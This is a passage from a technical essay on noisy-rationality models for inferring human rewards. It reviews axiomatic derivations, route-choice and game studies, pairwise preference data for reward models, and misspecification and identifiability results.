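Here 1/λ corresponds to β, and P₀ is how often she would choose the option, averaged over all the situations she thinks possible. If the options look alike to her beforehand, all the P₀ values are equal and we get ordinary noisy rationality. Otherwise, her expectations still influence her choices after she has investigated.

For example, suppose the back road is always worth 0, while the motorway is worth 1 when clear and −1 when congested. With λ = 1, the table shows how often she takes the motorway.

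| Chance that it is clear | On clear mornings | On congested mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .731 | .269 |
| 60% | .873 | .482 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, checking the traffic isn't worth the effort, so she always takes the motorway. A researcher who fitted ordinary noisy rationality to her congested mornings would infer an unlimited preference for the motorway, even though it is the worse road on those mornings. With the numbers in the second row, he would overestimate the motorway's advantage by 0.93 on both kinds of morning.

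P₀ acts as a base measure in the formula. In the discussion of duplicate routes, the researcher had to choose the base measure. In this model it comes from the commuter's beliefs and the cost of information, so asking what traffic she expects would help him work it out. The model also handles red and blue buses correctly. If she knows that they are equally good, she treats them as one option, so repainting half the buses doesn't make her drive less.

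### Chance and choice

Pitis derives the formula from axioms for an ideal agent, starting from a conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. The commuter's roads are worth −5 and −6, so with β = 1 her choices are worth −5.269 on average. But the soft maximum in the causal entropy rule values her choice at log(exp(−5) + exp(−6)) = −4.687. The difference of 0.582 is the entropy of her choice.

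Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. A traffic jam is chance, and the usual averaging applies to it. When the commuter picks a road herself, she could have picked differently, and Pitis argues that this freedom can be worth more than a lottery that sends her down each road equally often. The entropy term is the price of that freedom. Four conditions determine it:

- Policy IIA: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values.
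- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Policy monotonicity: better actions are more likely.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never makes the menu worse.

Pitis also assumes expected utility for chance events, consistent planning over time, and at least three actions. The theorem is that an agent satisfies all this if and only if, for some positive β, it follows the step-by-step rule that Ziebart derived from causal entropy:

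P(action) = exp(βQ) ÷ Σ exp(βQ)

V(state) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(βQ)

Q and V are again the scores of actions and states, but here the agent may care less about later rewards. The action-level version of noisy rationality doesn't satisfy the theorem.

The first half of the proof is Luce's argument. For the second, let f(p) be the value that the menu loses when we remove an action that the agent chooses with probability p. The value of a menu can't depend on the order in which we add its actions, which gives equations for f with only one solution:

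f(p) = −(1/β) × log(1 − p)

So closing the back road, which the commuter takes on 27% of mornings, would lower the value of her options by −log(.731) = 0.313 units. She loses exactly that much if she has good reasons for her trips on the back road. If those trips are mistakes, closing the road helps her, so her actual average reward violates the condition that extra options never hurt. Pitis's value conditions therefore suit a chooser with hidden reasons much better than one who makes errors.

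Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption on which much of the result depends, and says that the axioms are meant prescriptively, to constrain what an agent should do, whereas Luce was trying to model human choice. The theorem may give a robot designer a reason to use noisy rationality, but a researcher inferring a commuter's reward has to show separately that the commuter meets its conditions.

Even for robots, Policy IIA is open to question. Pitis gives the example of Thompson sampling, a sensible way to explore that violates IIA. An agent that is unsure what its options are worth draws one possible value for each at random and picks the option with the highest. In the example, option a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, b is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4, and c is worth 3. With only a and b available, the agent favours a by 3 to 1. Adding c reduces the odds of a over b to 2 to 1,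 because c has the highest value in one of the three cases where the agent would have picked a.

### When there are only two options

Most chatbot reward models are fitted to choices between two answers. With only two options, IIA has no effect, because there is no third to add or remove. The probability of choosing an option can be any increasing function of the reward difference, as long as the two probabilities add up to 1. Value IIA doesn't determine the function either, because its proof also needs three actions.

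The function matters because developers use it to convert win rates into scores. The table shows the score difference implied by each of several win rates, divided by the difference implied by a 75% win rate.

| Win rate | Gumbel noise | Normal noise | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| .75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| .90 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.32 |
| .99 | 4.18 | 3.45 | 5.64 |

The better answer is the same in every column, but the trade-offs differ. Suppose annotators compare two chatbots on five questions. They prefer the first chatbot's answer 99% of the time on one question and the second chatbot's answer 75% of the time on each of the other four. The first chatbot has the higher total score under Gumbel noise (4.18 to 4), but the second has the higher total under normal noise (4 to 3.45). IIA gives no reason to prefer one result to the other.

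Pairwise data can still test the formula if annotators compare three or more answers to the same question in pairs. With only two answers, any win rate fits the formula. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that for binary choices, the classical justification rests on Luce's product rule instead of his choice axiom. The product rule requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C 90% of the time.

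Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the product rule fails, the standard method finds the noisy rationality model closest in relative entropy to the true win rates, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the method scores A about 1.5 higher than C. If annotators hardly ever compare A with C, the difference approaches 2.2. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so the extra 0.7 comes only from the developers' choice of pairs.

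A perfect fit doesn't show that annotators are noisily rational either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the noisy rationality formula holds automatically if the preferred and rejected answers to each question come independently from two sources. A developer might create such data without anyone comparing answers, by labelling a strong chatbot's answers as preferred and a weak chatbot's as rejected. If the strong chatbot gives a particular answer 20% of the time and the weak one gives it 5% of the time, that answer's score is log(.20 ÷ .05) = 1.39, up to a constant.

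Pairwise comparisons can also hide disagreement among annotators. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so noisy rationality scores all three equally and predicts that B will come first a third of the time, even though no annotator ranks it first.

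### Do the derivations support one another?

Pitis considers it significant that arguments from noise, information costs and axioms all lead to the same formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also list Luce's axiom, maximum entropy and the effort of thinking as justifications for the formula, though they describe random utility as an alternative model. The agreement would be impressive if the arguments were independent.

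But much of it is mathematical equivalence. Luce's axiom and independent Gumbel noise allow exactly the same choice probabilities, so evidence for or against one counts equally for or against the other. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) shows a similar connection between noise and information costs. Every noise distribution in a very broad class has its own version of entropy. A person whose information costs are measured by that entropy chooses with the same probabilities as one whose rewards are disturbed by the corresponding noise. Gumbel noise corresponds to Shannon's entropy, and normal noise to a different one.

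The link comes from the average noise of the option that the person chooses. For the commuter with β = 1, the Gumbel noise added to the chosen road's reward averages 0.582 above the noise's overall mean. This difference is both the entropy of her choice and Pitis's premium for being free to choose. The same calculation for normal noise gives a different premium. If normal noise had become the default in reward inference, its defenders could also have derived it from an information cost.

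The exponential's rivals can also be derived from both noise and costly thinking, so having both derivations doesn't set it apart. It differs from them in satisfying IIA, and each of its derivations relies on a related assumption. Random utility assumes that the noise on different options is independent. Fosgerau and colleagues point out that Shannon's entropy rules out information spillovers, in which learning about one option also gives information about others that share its features. Shore and Johnson's argument for maximum entropy similarly relies on treating things as unrelated by default. This kind of assumption is doubtful in all these derivations when two routes share a bridge, so I would count their agreement as little more than one piece of support.

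Matějka and McKay's model is a partial exception, because the commuter's beliefs can connect the options before she investigates them. As a result, the model gives the right answer about the buses but reduces to noisy rationality only when the options look alike to her.

### Which claims about people can we test?

Luce's axiom is the easiest to test. Pitis suggests fixing two options and checking whether their log odds change when other options are added or removed. This also tests independent Gumbel noise. Random utility with unrestricted noise is much harder to refute. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, conclude that it can closely approximate many, though not all, of the behaviour patterns in the literature. A good fit from such a flexible model would be little evidence about whether the noise is Gumbel.

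Ortega and Braun's model predicts that when people have less time to think, β will fall and they will rely more on their habits. A commuter who usually takes the coast road should take it more often when rushed, even if it's slow. Ordinary noisy rationality predicts instead that her choice will become more random.

Rational inattention makes the most distinctive predictions. If the commuter's expectations and her menu stay the same, a change in the train service on a particular morning shouldn't affect the odds between her two roads. But adding a train to the menu may change those odds, and it can even make an existing option more popular, which no random utility model allows. For example, suppose driving is always worth 0, and the bus is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or −1. With λ = 1, it isn't worth checking which, so she always drives. A new train is worth 3 on the mornings when the bus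 is bad and −5 on the others. She now has a strong reason to check, and she takes the bus on almost every morning when it is good, so her use of the bus rises from zero to about half of all mornings.

Researchers have begun to test rational inattention on people. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* found that people chose less randomly between sooner and later rewards when the rewards were larger. The estimated β itself rose with the size of the rewards, as we would expect if people pay more attention when more is at stake. A model with a single β for all choices would not capture this increase.

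We can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether the commuter's trips on the back road are mistakes or have good reasons behind them, since both readings of the noise predict the same frequencies. A researcher would need other evidence, such as the commuter's explanation for taking the back road, or whether she would choose it again under the same conditions with more time to think.

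## How well does noisy rationality fit what people do?

A formula can predict people's choices without describing how they make them. A commuter who takes the motorway out of habit and one who compares the roads every morning may leave similar records, and noisy rationality can fit both. Some researchers have therefore tested how well the model predicts new choices, and found that it predicts routes fairly well. Others have checked whether people's errors follow the pattern it requires, and found them much less random than it implies.

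### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The original evidence comes from the Pittsburgh study, in which Ziebart and colleagues divided the taxi drivers' GPS records into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, fitted each model to a fifth of the rest, and tested it on the remaining 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

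| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, best route by its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path-level | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum margin model uses weights chosen to make the observed routes clearly better than the alternatives, and it does not model error. The action-level model appears twice because its most probable route is not always the best one according to its weights.

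The path-level model came first on every measure, but the two matching scores hardly test the exponential formula. They depend only on the model's most probable route, which for the path-level model is always the one with the highest reward. That route would be the same if β were ten times larger, or under any other rule that makes better routes more likely. The noise model affects these scores only through the weights inferred with it. The path-level weights beat the action-level ones by about one percentage point on shared distance and about two on the share of trips that were at least 90% matched.

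The last column does test the whole distribution. The path-level model gave a typical trip a probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-level model. (Ziebart and colleagues say in one place that this measure covers the training trips and in another that it covers the withheld ones.) However, they fitted the path-level model within a limited set of reasonably good routes, which raises the probability of every route in the set. If the action-level model also had to assign probability to stranger routes, that accounts for part of its lower probability for a typical trip.

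The choice of trips also made the test easier. Ziebart and colleagues split the data by trip, so the same drivers presumably supplied both the training and the test routes. They also discarded some trips, which may have included ones where a driver got lost and circled the block, the kind of mistake that a model of error ought to predict.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a far larger test, the project that trained on 110 million trips. The Google researchers first compared several assumptions about drivers in and around nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. The table gives the share of car trips for which the highest-reward route matched the driver's route exactly.

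| Assumption about drivers | Simple reward | Richest reward |
|---|---|---|
| No model of error (maximum margin) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action-level noisy rationality | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Path-level noisy rationality | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Mixture of the two | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The simple reward is a weighted sum of road features. The richest reward adds a neural network and a separate number for every stretch of road. For comparison, always predicting the fastest route matched 40.3% of trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for U-turns and the like raised this to 42.7%.

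Allowing for error improved the match by about three percentage points and a richer reward improved it by about five, but choosing between the path-level and action-level rules made almost no difference. The path-level model also did not keep the advantage it had in Pittsburgh on the probability of whole trips. With the simple reward, the action-level model gave Google's test trips a higher probability, both for cars and for two-wheelers such as mopeds. With the richest reward, the path-level model gave car trips a slightly higher probability than the action-level model did, but gave two-wheeler trips a lower one.

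The mixed model includes all possible routes for the next ten steps and uses only the best route after that. The Google researchers suggest that drivers may do something similar, weighing the nearby alternatives and approximating the rest. That is plausible, but the evidence is a lead of 0.2 percentage points, which they count as significant at a lenient threshold of p < .122. When trained on worldwide data, the mixed model matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with penalties.

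The drivers on these trips had Google Maps navigation switched on, so many were presumably following a route it had suggested. The researchers also excluded trips that were unusually long or contained loops, which again removes some of the worst mistakes from the test.

A model can also predict well with weights that don't represent preferences. In Nottingham, Google's data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which offset the penalty for private roads. This improved its predictions by correcting the mistake in the data, and it isn't evidence that drivers like gated roads. Because the program learns a separate reward for every stretch of road, each reward could reflect map errors, habits or real preferences, and you can't tell which from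 the program's accuracy.

Transport researchers know the step-by-step rule as recursive logit, which *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) presents as a random utility model with independent noise on each possible next step. It is still a standard baseline, for example in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026). But according to *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025), programs that learn patterns directly from data often predict routes much more accurately than models based on a theory of choice, so they are an option for anyone who cares only about prediction. In one study it reviews, such a program needed no predefined utility function and predicted pedestrians' routes better than the traditional models did.

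If better prediction were enough to justify a model of choice, these programs would be better justified than noisy rationality, even though some of them contain no reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review, describes newer versions of recursive logit in which the amount of noise varies from place to place and similar routes share some of that noise. It also points out that choices can be correlated for several reasons, and that a neural network may improve prediction without identifying which reason applies.

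### Errors that repeat

Once we fix the rewards and β, noisy rationality treats every choice as an independent random draw. Suppose that for each of 100 commuters the motorway is 1 unit better than the back road, and β is 1. The model then predicts that about 73 of them will take the motorway on any given morning. We would see that count if each commuter chose at random with those odds, but also if 73 always took the motorway and 27 always took the back road. Following each commuter for ten mornings would distinguish the two cases. Only about four of the hundred would use the same road every time if their choices were independent, whereas all hundred would if they had fixed habits.

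In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) looked for such habits in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The game's scoring supplies the reward, so they tested predictions of each player's next move. In all three kitchens they studied, noisy rationality did no better than random guessing. Players who returned to the same situation often repeated the same poor move, while the model kept predicting a better one.

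Their alternative applies the exponential rule to policies. A policy is a complete way of playing, which gives the probability of each action in every situation:

P(policy) ∝ q(policy) × exp(β × expected reward of the policy)

Here q is the base measure. Each observed move shifts probability towards policies that make such moves likely, so the model learns a player's habits within a three-minute game. It predicted players nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other people.

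This model's predictions depend heavily on the base measure. Suppose two roads are equally good and the commuter has just taken the back road four mornings in a row. Noisy rationality still gives a probability of 50% that the commuter takes it on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan's preferred base measure, which puts more weight on policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation, raises that to 95%. A uniform base measure gives 83%. They tried both kinds on the Overcooked players, and the one that favours consistency predicted better. Maximum entropy can produce either noisy rationality or this model, depending on whether the researcher counts paths or policies as the options, so the principle doesn't settle whether to expect habits.

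The comparison was somewhat unfair to noisy rationality. Most of the recorded moves were "stay" (the player did nothing). Noisy rationality predicted better when Laidlaw and Dragan left these out, though still not as well as their own model. They also chose β in advance instead of fitting it to the players. A fitted β should predict at least as well as random guessing on the data used to fit it, because β = 0 is random guessing. But no value of β would let the model learn from a repeated mistake if the reward is fixed.

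Cundy and Filan found another kind of structure in thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. They supposed that players often head for a familiar page, such as the one on Europe, and continue from there. Their model applies noisy rationality to whole sub-plans, such as "get to Europe", as well as to single links. They then used a program to predict, from a player's first few clicks, which of two equally distant articles was the target. It was right 66% of the time with sub-plans and 62% without them, compared with 50% for guessing. Without sub-plans, changing β, which sets the amount of noise, made almost no difference to how well the model fitted, so it couldn't make up for the missing structure.

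### What do people compare?

The exponential formula also needs the right quantity in the exponent. Researchers usually assume that people comparing two short clips of behaviour favour the one with the higher total reward. Suppose one clip shows the commuter driving towards her office and another shows her driving away from it. Both drives take five minutes, so the usual model predicts that viewers will be evenly split, but almost everyone would prefer the first.

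Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. If a clip has no random outcomes, its regret is

best total attainable from the start − (reward during the clip + best total attainable from the end)

With a reward of −1 per minute, driving towards the office has a regret of 0. Driving away has a regret of 10, because she wastes five minutes and needs another five to get back.

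Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple delivery game. People recruited online learned that a van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and usually paid a dollar or two per move. The participants then compared pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted these better than total reward did, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The average log loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means the two models typically gave people's answers probabilities of about 57% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

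Both models use the exponential formula, so this experiment doesn't test the formula itself. To measure the fit, Knox and colleagues had to tell people what to value, and people might judge differently when the reward is their own. For chatbots, the difference between the two models mostly disappears, because annotators usually judge single answers instead of sequences of actions.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the same game to test whether they could make people follow a chosen preference model. The table shows whether each change moved people's answers significantly towards that model.

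| Change | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant score for each clip | 39–43 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Training people to use the rule | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Training, then comparing clips from a new game | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes (p < .05) | No |

The control group in the last row was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and another group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This small change in wording made total reward fit the answers better. The groups were small, but the result suggests that no single model of comparison is right for people in general, because their answers depend partly on what the researcher asks.

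Better agreement with a model doesn't guarantee a better inferred reward, either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people trained to judge by total reward did so, but that rewards learned from their answers produced worse behaviour than rewards learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to identifiability. Adding $2 to the reward for every move changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so the answers can't rule it out. But it could turn a $1 cost per move into a $1 gain, and the van would then maximize its reward by never arriving.

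### Is β stable?

Many researchers use one value of β for everyone and for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this practice in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions in a grid game. In the demonstrations, they steered a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if they did nothing, but they had no time limit for the comparisons.

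Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to each person's feedback on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. For demonstrations, this gave better results than assuming β = 1 (p = .02), but it made no significant difference for comparisons (p = .34), which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult, so the study is better evidence that a single β can fail than of how much β varies in ordinary use.

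The experimenters could fit β only because they had told people which reward to pursue. A researcher can't assign a commuter her reasons for driving to work, so he might hope to measure her β in a laboratory game and apply it to her commute. Psychologists have tested whether such measurements carry over, using tasks in which people learn by trial and error which options pay best. Their models of these tasks include a parameter, called inverse temperature or reward sensitivity, that corresponds to β.

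*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters and relation to mental health symptoms* compared this number across tasks in about 550 people. The highest correlation between any two tasks was only 0.23, or 0.35 after allowing for estimation error, so a person's β in one of those tasks accounts for roughly 5% to 12% of the variation in the other. A possible reason, given in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, is that the same parameter can reflect different mental processes in different tasks.

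The number isn't very stable within a single task either. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart, and rated the reliability of reward sensitivity as only fair. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, people played a learning game repeatedly, and lasting differences between them accounted for about a third of the variation in reward sensitivity.

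Practice can change it too. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, average reward sensitivity almost tripled between the first session and one three days later, then levelled off. If the commuter's β rose from 1 to 3 as she got used to a new route planner, she would go from taking the motorway on 73% of mornings to 95%. A researcher who kept β at 1 would conclude that the motorway's advantage over the back road had tripled, even though her preferences had not changed.

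## What happens to the inferred reward when the noise model is wrong?

A researcher who gets the commuter's β wrong will still infer correctly which road she prefers, but will misjudge how strongly she prefers it. Other mistakes about how she chooses can reverse the inferred preference. To see which ones do, we can start with what the researcher could learn from her choices if the model were exactly right.

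### What unlimited data can settle

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data, under a given model of choice, would determine it. Under noisy rationality, the scale of a reward is not identifiable unless the researcher already knows β, because only the product of the two affects choices. The commuter's price of 80 cents a minute doesn't depend on β, which cancels out when one fitted weight is divided by another. But if her fitted weights are twice her neighbour's, she may care twice as much about everything or choose more carefully. A city planner who added up fitted rewards to decide whose road to widen would favour careful drivers over careless ones. The scale also matters in chatbot training, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

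Other changes to a reward leave behaviour the same at any scale. Suppose the commuter can stop at a café on her way to work. If we add 10 to her reward for arriving at the café and subtract 10 for leaving it, every trip has the same total as before, so no record of her trips could rule out the new reward. This is a case of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

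The discount factor γ is the weight a person gives to a reward that comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step is worth 9 now.

Moving reward between the possible results of one action can also leave behavior unchanged. In the earlier example, the bridge is equally likely to be clear (worth −1) or jammed (worth −6), and under the step-by-step rule only the average of these values affects the driver's choice. She would behave the same way if a clear bridge were worth −6 to her and a jammed one −1.

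Skalse and Abate proved that, for a known β, the action-level and causal entropy models determine the reward up to shaping and this kind of redistribution. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, so the ambiguity is harmless if the model is right and the researcher uses the reward in the environment where they learned it. Assuming perfect rationality leaves the reward much more ambiguous, because two rewards can have the same best policy and rank all the others differently.

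The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the city widens the bridge so that it jams on only 10% of mornings. Under the driver's true reward, the bridge is now worth −1.5 on average, which beats the road's −2. Under the swapped reward, it is worth −5.5, so the road still looks better. Skalse and Abate show that even a slight change in the probabilities or the discount factor removes any general guarantee. The swap can occur when a program learns a separate number for every event, but not when a researcher computes the reward from minutes of travel, because a jam takes longer.

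Noisy choosers can reveal more about their reward than perfect ones. Suppose every hypothesis about the commuter's reward favours the motorway, but by different amounts. If she chose perfectly, she would take the motorway every morning under all of them, so her choices would not help distinguish between them. A noisy chooser takes the back road more often when the difference in reward is small, so the frequency of her lapses indicates the size of the difference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some two-option problems, noisy behaviour identifies the reward exactly while perfectly rational behaviour gives no information about it. However, inferring the difference in reward from her lapses requires knowing how their frequency depends on it.

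### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

Suppose we don't know how the commuter chooses her route. She takes the motorway on 73% of mornings, and we want to infer both her reward and her way of choosing.

| How she chooses | Motorway's advantage to her |
|---|---|
| Noisy rationality, β = 1 | 1 |
| Noisy rationality, β = 0.1 | 10 |
| Tends to pick what she likes less, β = −1 | −1 |
| Takes the motorway 73% of the time, whatever it is worth | Any number |

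Every row predicts the same choices, and raising the toll doesn't help tell them apart. If she then uses the motorway less, she may dislike paying and be acting on her preferences, or enjoy paying and be acting against them.

Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out the perverse ones. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied what happens if a program learns a reward together with a planner, their term for the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a program that favours planner-reward pairs that are simple overall always has degenerate solutions available. Given any planner and reward that fit, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, which adds hardly anything to the description. We can also treat the commuter as perfectly rational and say that she wants to do exactly what she did. A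 true account of her errors would have to cover distraction, habit and much else, so it could well be longer than either.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't make the perverse explanations plausible. Everyone rejects them, but does so using a belief about people that didn't come from observing the trips.

Economists found a similar limit in models of repeated choice. John Rust, and later Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices determine rewards in these models only after the researcher fixes the distribution of the noise, the discount factor and the reward of one option in each state. For the commuter, 73% implies an advantage of 1 for the motorway if the noise is independent and Gumbel, and 1.12 if it is normal with the same standard deviation. If her unseen reasons favour the back road by 1 unit on average, the motorway has an advantage of 2 in the features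 the researcher can see. All three answers fit her choices perfectly, and a researcher who adopts the exponential formula because he knows nothing about her errors has still picked one of them.

### Which mistakes are harmless?

In practice, researchers assume a model of choice and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made that hope precise. Let f be the model the researcher assumes, g the rule the person really follows, and R her true reward. With unlimited data, the researcher ends up with a reward R′ that makes his model reproduce her behaviour:

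f(R′) = g(R)

The model f is robust to g if R′ is close enough to R, whatever R is. "Close enough" can mean that R′ has the same best policies as R or, more strictly, that it ranks all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f would succeed if it were correct, and that it can explain any behaviour that g produces.

| Assumed model | Tolerated if only the best policies matter | Tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
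|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Action-level noisy rationality | Any rule that sometimes takes every action and favours the best ones | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy | Some rules, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

A model of perfect rationality treats a person's behaviour as a list of the best actions. If the behaviour deviates from the model at all, the list is wrong, and so is the policy inferred from it.

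The action-level model's estimate of the best policy is much less sensitive to errors in the noise model. Suppose the commuter with routes of 10, 20 and 40 minutes takes the fastest on 80% of mornings and each of the others on 10%, because she picks at random when she isn't paying attention. The model correctly infers that the fastest route is best. But it also infers that the other two are equally bad, each about 2.1 units worse than the fastest, although she would much rather lose 10 minutes than 30. The model assumes that worse mistakes are rarer, but she takes the two slower routes equally often.

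The causal entropy model falls between the other two in robustness. It is less robust than the action-level model because it can give a worse action a higher probability than a better one if more good options follow the worse action. This is awkward for the maximum entropy defence because the less robust noisy model is the one with the better justification. Derivation A leads to the causal entropy model, not to the action-level one.

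Suppose again that a driver has three routes, two of which share a first turn, and that these two are equally good and slightly better than the separate route. She takes the shared turn on 60% of mornings and then chooses between its two routes at random, so the routes' shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The action-level model correctly infers from the 60% that the best routes lie beyond the shared turn. The causal entropy model compares whole routes, so it wrongly infers that the separate route is best, by log(.4 ÷ .3), or 0.29 units. If all three routes were equally good, this model would predict the shared turn on two-thirds of mornings, because two of the three routes follow it, so a share of 60% counts as evidence against those two routes.

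A researcher who spreads probability as evenly as possible over routes is therefore making a specific assumption about turns. The action-level model isn't always safer, though. If the driver followed the causal entropy rule and we used the action-level model, the error would run in the opposite direction, as it did in the earlier example with three equally good routes. So we need to know which mistakes people make, as well as how many kinds of mistake a model can tolerate.

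### How large can the error be?

These results treat an inferred reward as either right or wrong, so a small mistake in how it ranks policies counts as much as a complete reversal. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking. A year later they tested this with a measure of distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are nearly unrelated.

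Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that however small the mistake in the discount factor or in the probabilities of random outcomes, the error in the inferred reward has no bound below 0.5 that holds for every reward. This applies to perfect rationality and to both noisy models. But a wrong β causes no error on this measure.

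The café example shows how a small mistake can matter a lot. Suppose driving straight to work is worth 1, and the researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when the correct value is 0.9.

| | Arriving at café | Leaving for work | Café trip at γ = 0.89 | Café trip at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward B | −178 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

The two rewards are equivalent under the researcher's discount factor, so no data can help him choose between them. Under the correct discount factor, reward A favours driving straight to work and reward B favours the café. A smaller error in the discount factor requires larger entries in reward B, but the general theory sets no limit on their size.

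A sensible researcher would never propose reward B. If her reward is a weighted sum of dollars and minutes, with the toll due now and the minutes one step later, and she assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, she overestimates the weight on minutes by only about 1%. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the rewards under consideration may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still included. For example, if only one event carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. So the theorems are a weak objection to a model with two or 22 well-chosen features, but a more serious one to a neural network that can assign reward to anything.

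They also proved that, in every model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, small changes in behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. A commuter who prefers the motorway by 0.004 units takes it on 50.1% of mornings, and one who prefers the back road by the same amount takes the motorway on 49.9%. It would take hundreds of thousands of mornings to tell them apart.

This may not be harmless, even though neither commuter seems to care much, because with β unknown we can't tell someone who hardly cares from someone who cares a great deal but chooses very carelessly. Requiring the reward to be large doesn't help, because most of a large reward may consist of shaping terms that have no effect on behaviour.

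### When better models do give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward with a list of parameters and measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the error in the choice model as the relative entropy between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

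A small error in the noise model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person for whom the modelling error is arbitrarily small but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose a researcher records a driver at 63.27 km/h and infers that she likes to go fast, but drivers who like to go slowly are unusually likely to choose exactly this speed. If this quirk covers a narrow enough band of speeds, it hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the researcher's model of them is almost perfect. But it makes the recorded speed far more probable for a driver who likes to go slowly than for one who likes to go fast, so he should have inferred that she likes to go slowly.

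They consider such people unlikely, which seems right, since such a person would have to be fond of exactly the speed that the researcher happened to record.

The good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward parameters change, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. If someone has come to prefer chocolate to vanilla as chocolate's reward rises, a further rise must not send her back to vanilla. Under this condition,

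average squared reward error ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average relative entropy

so improving the model of choice lowers the limit on the error.

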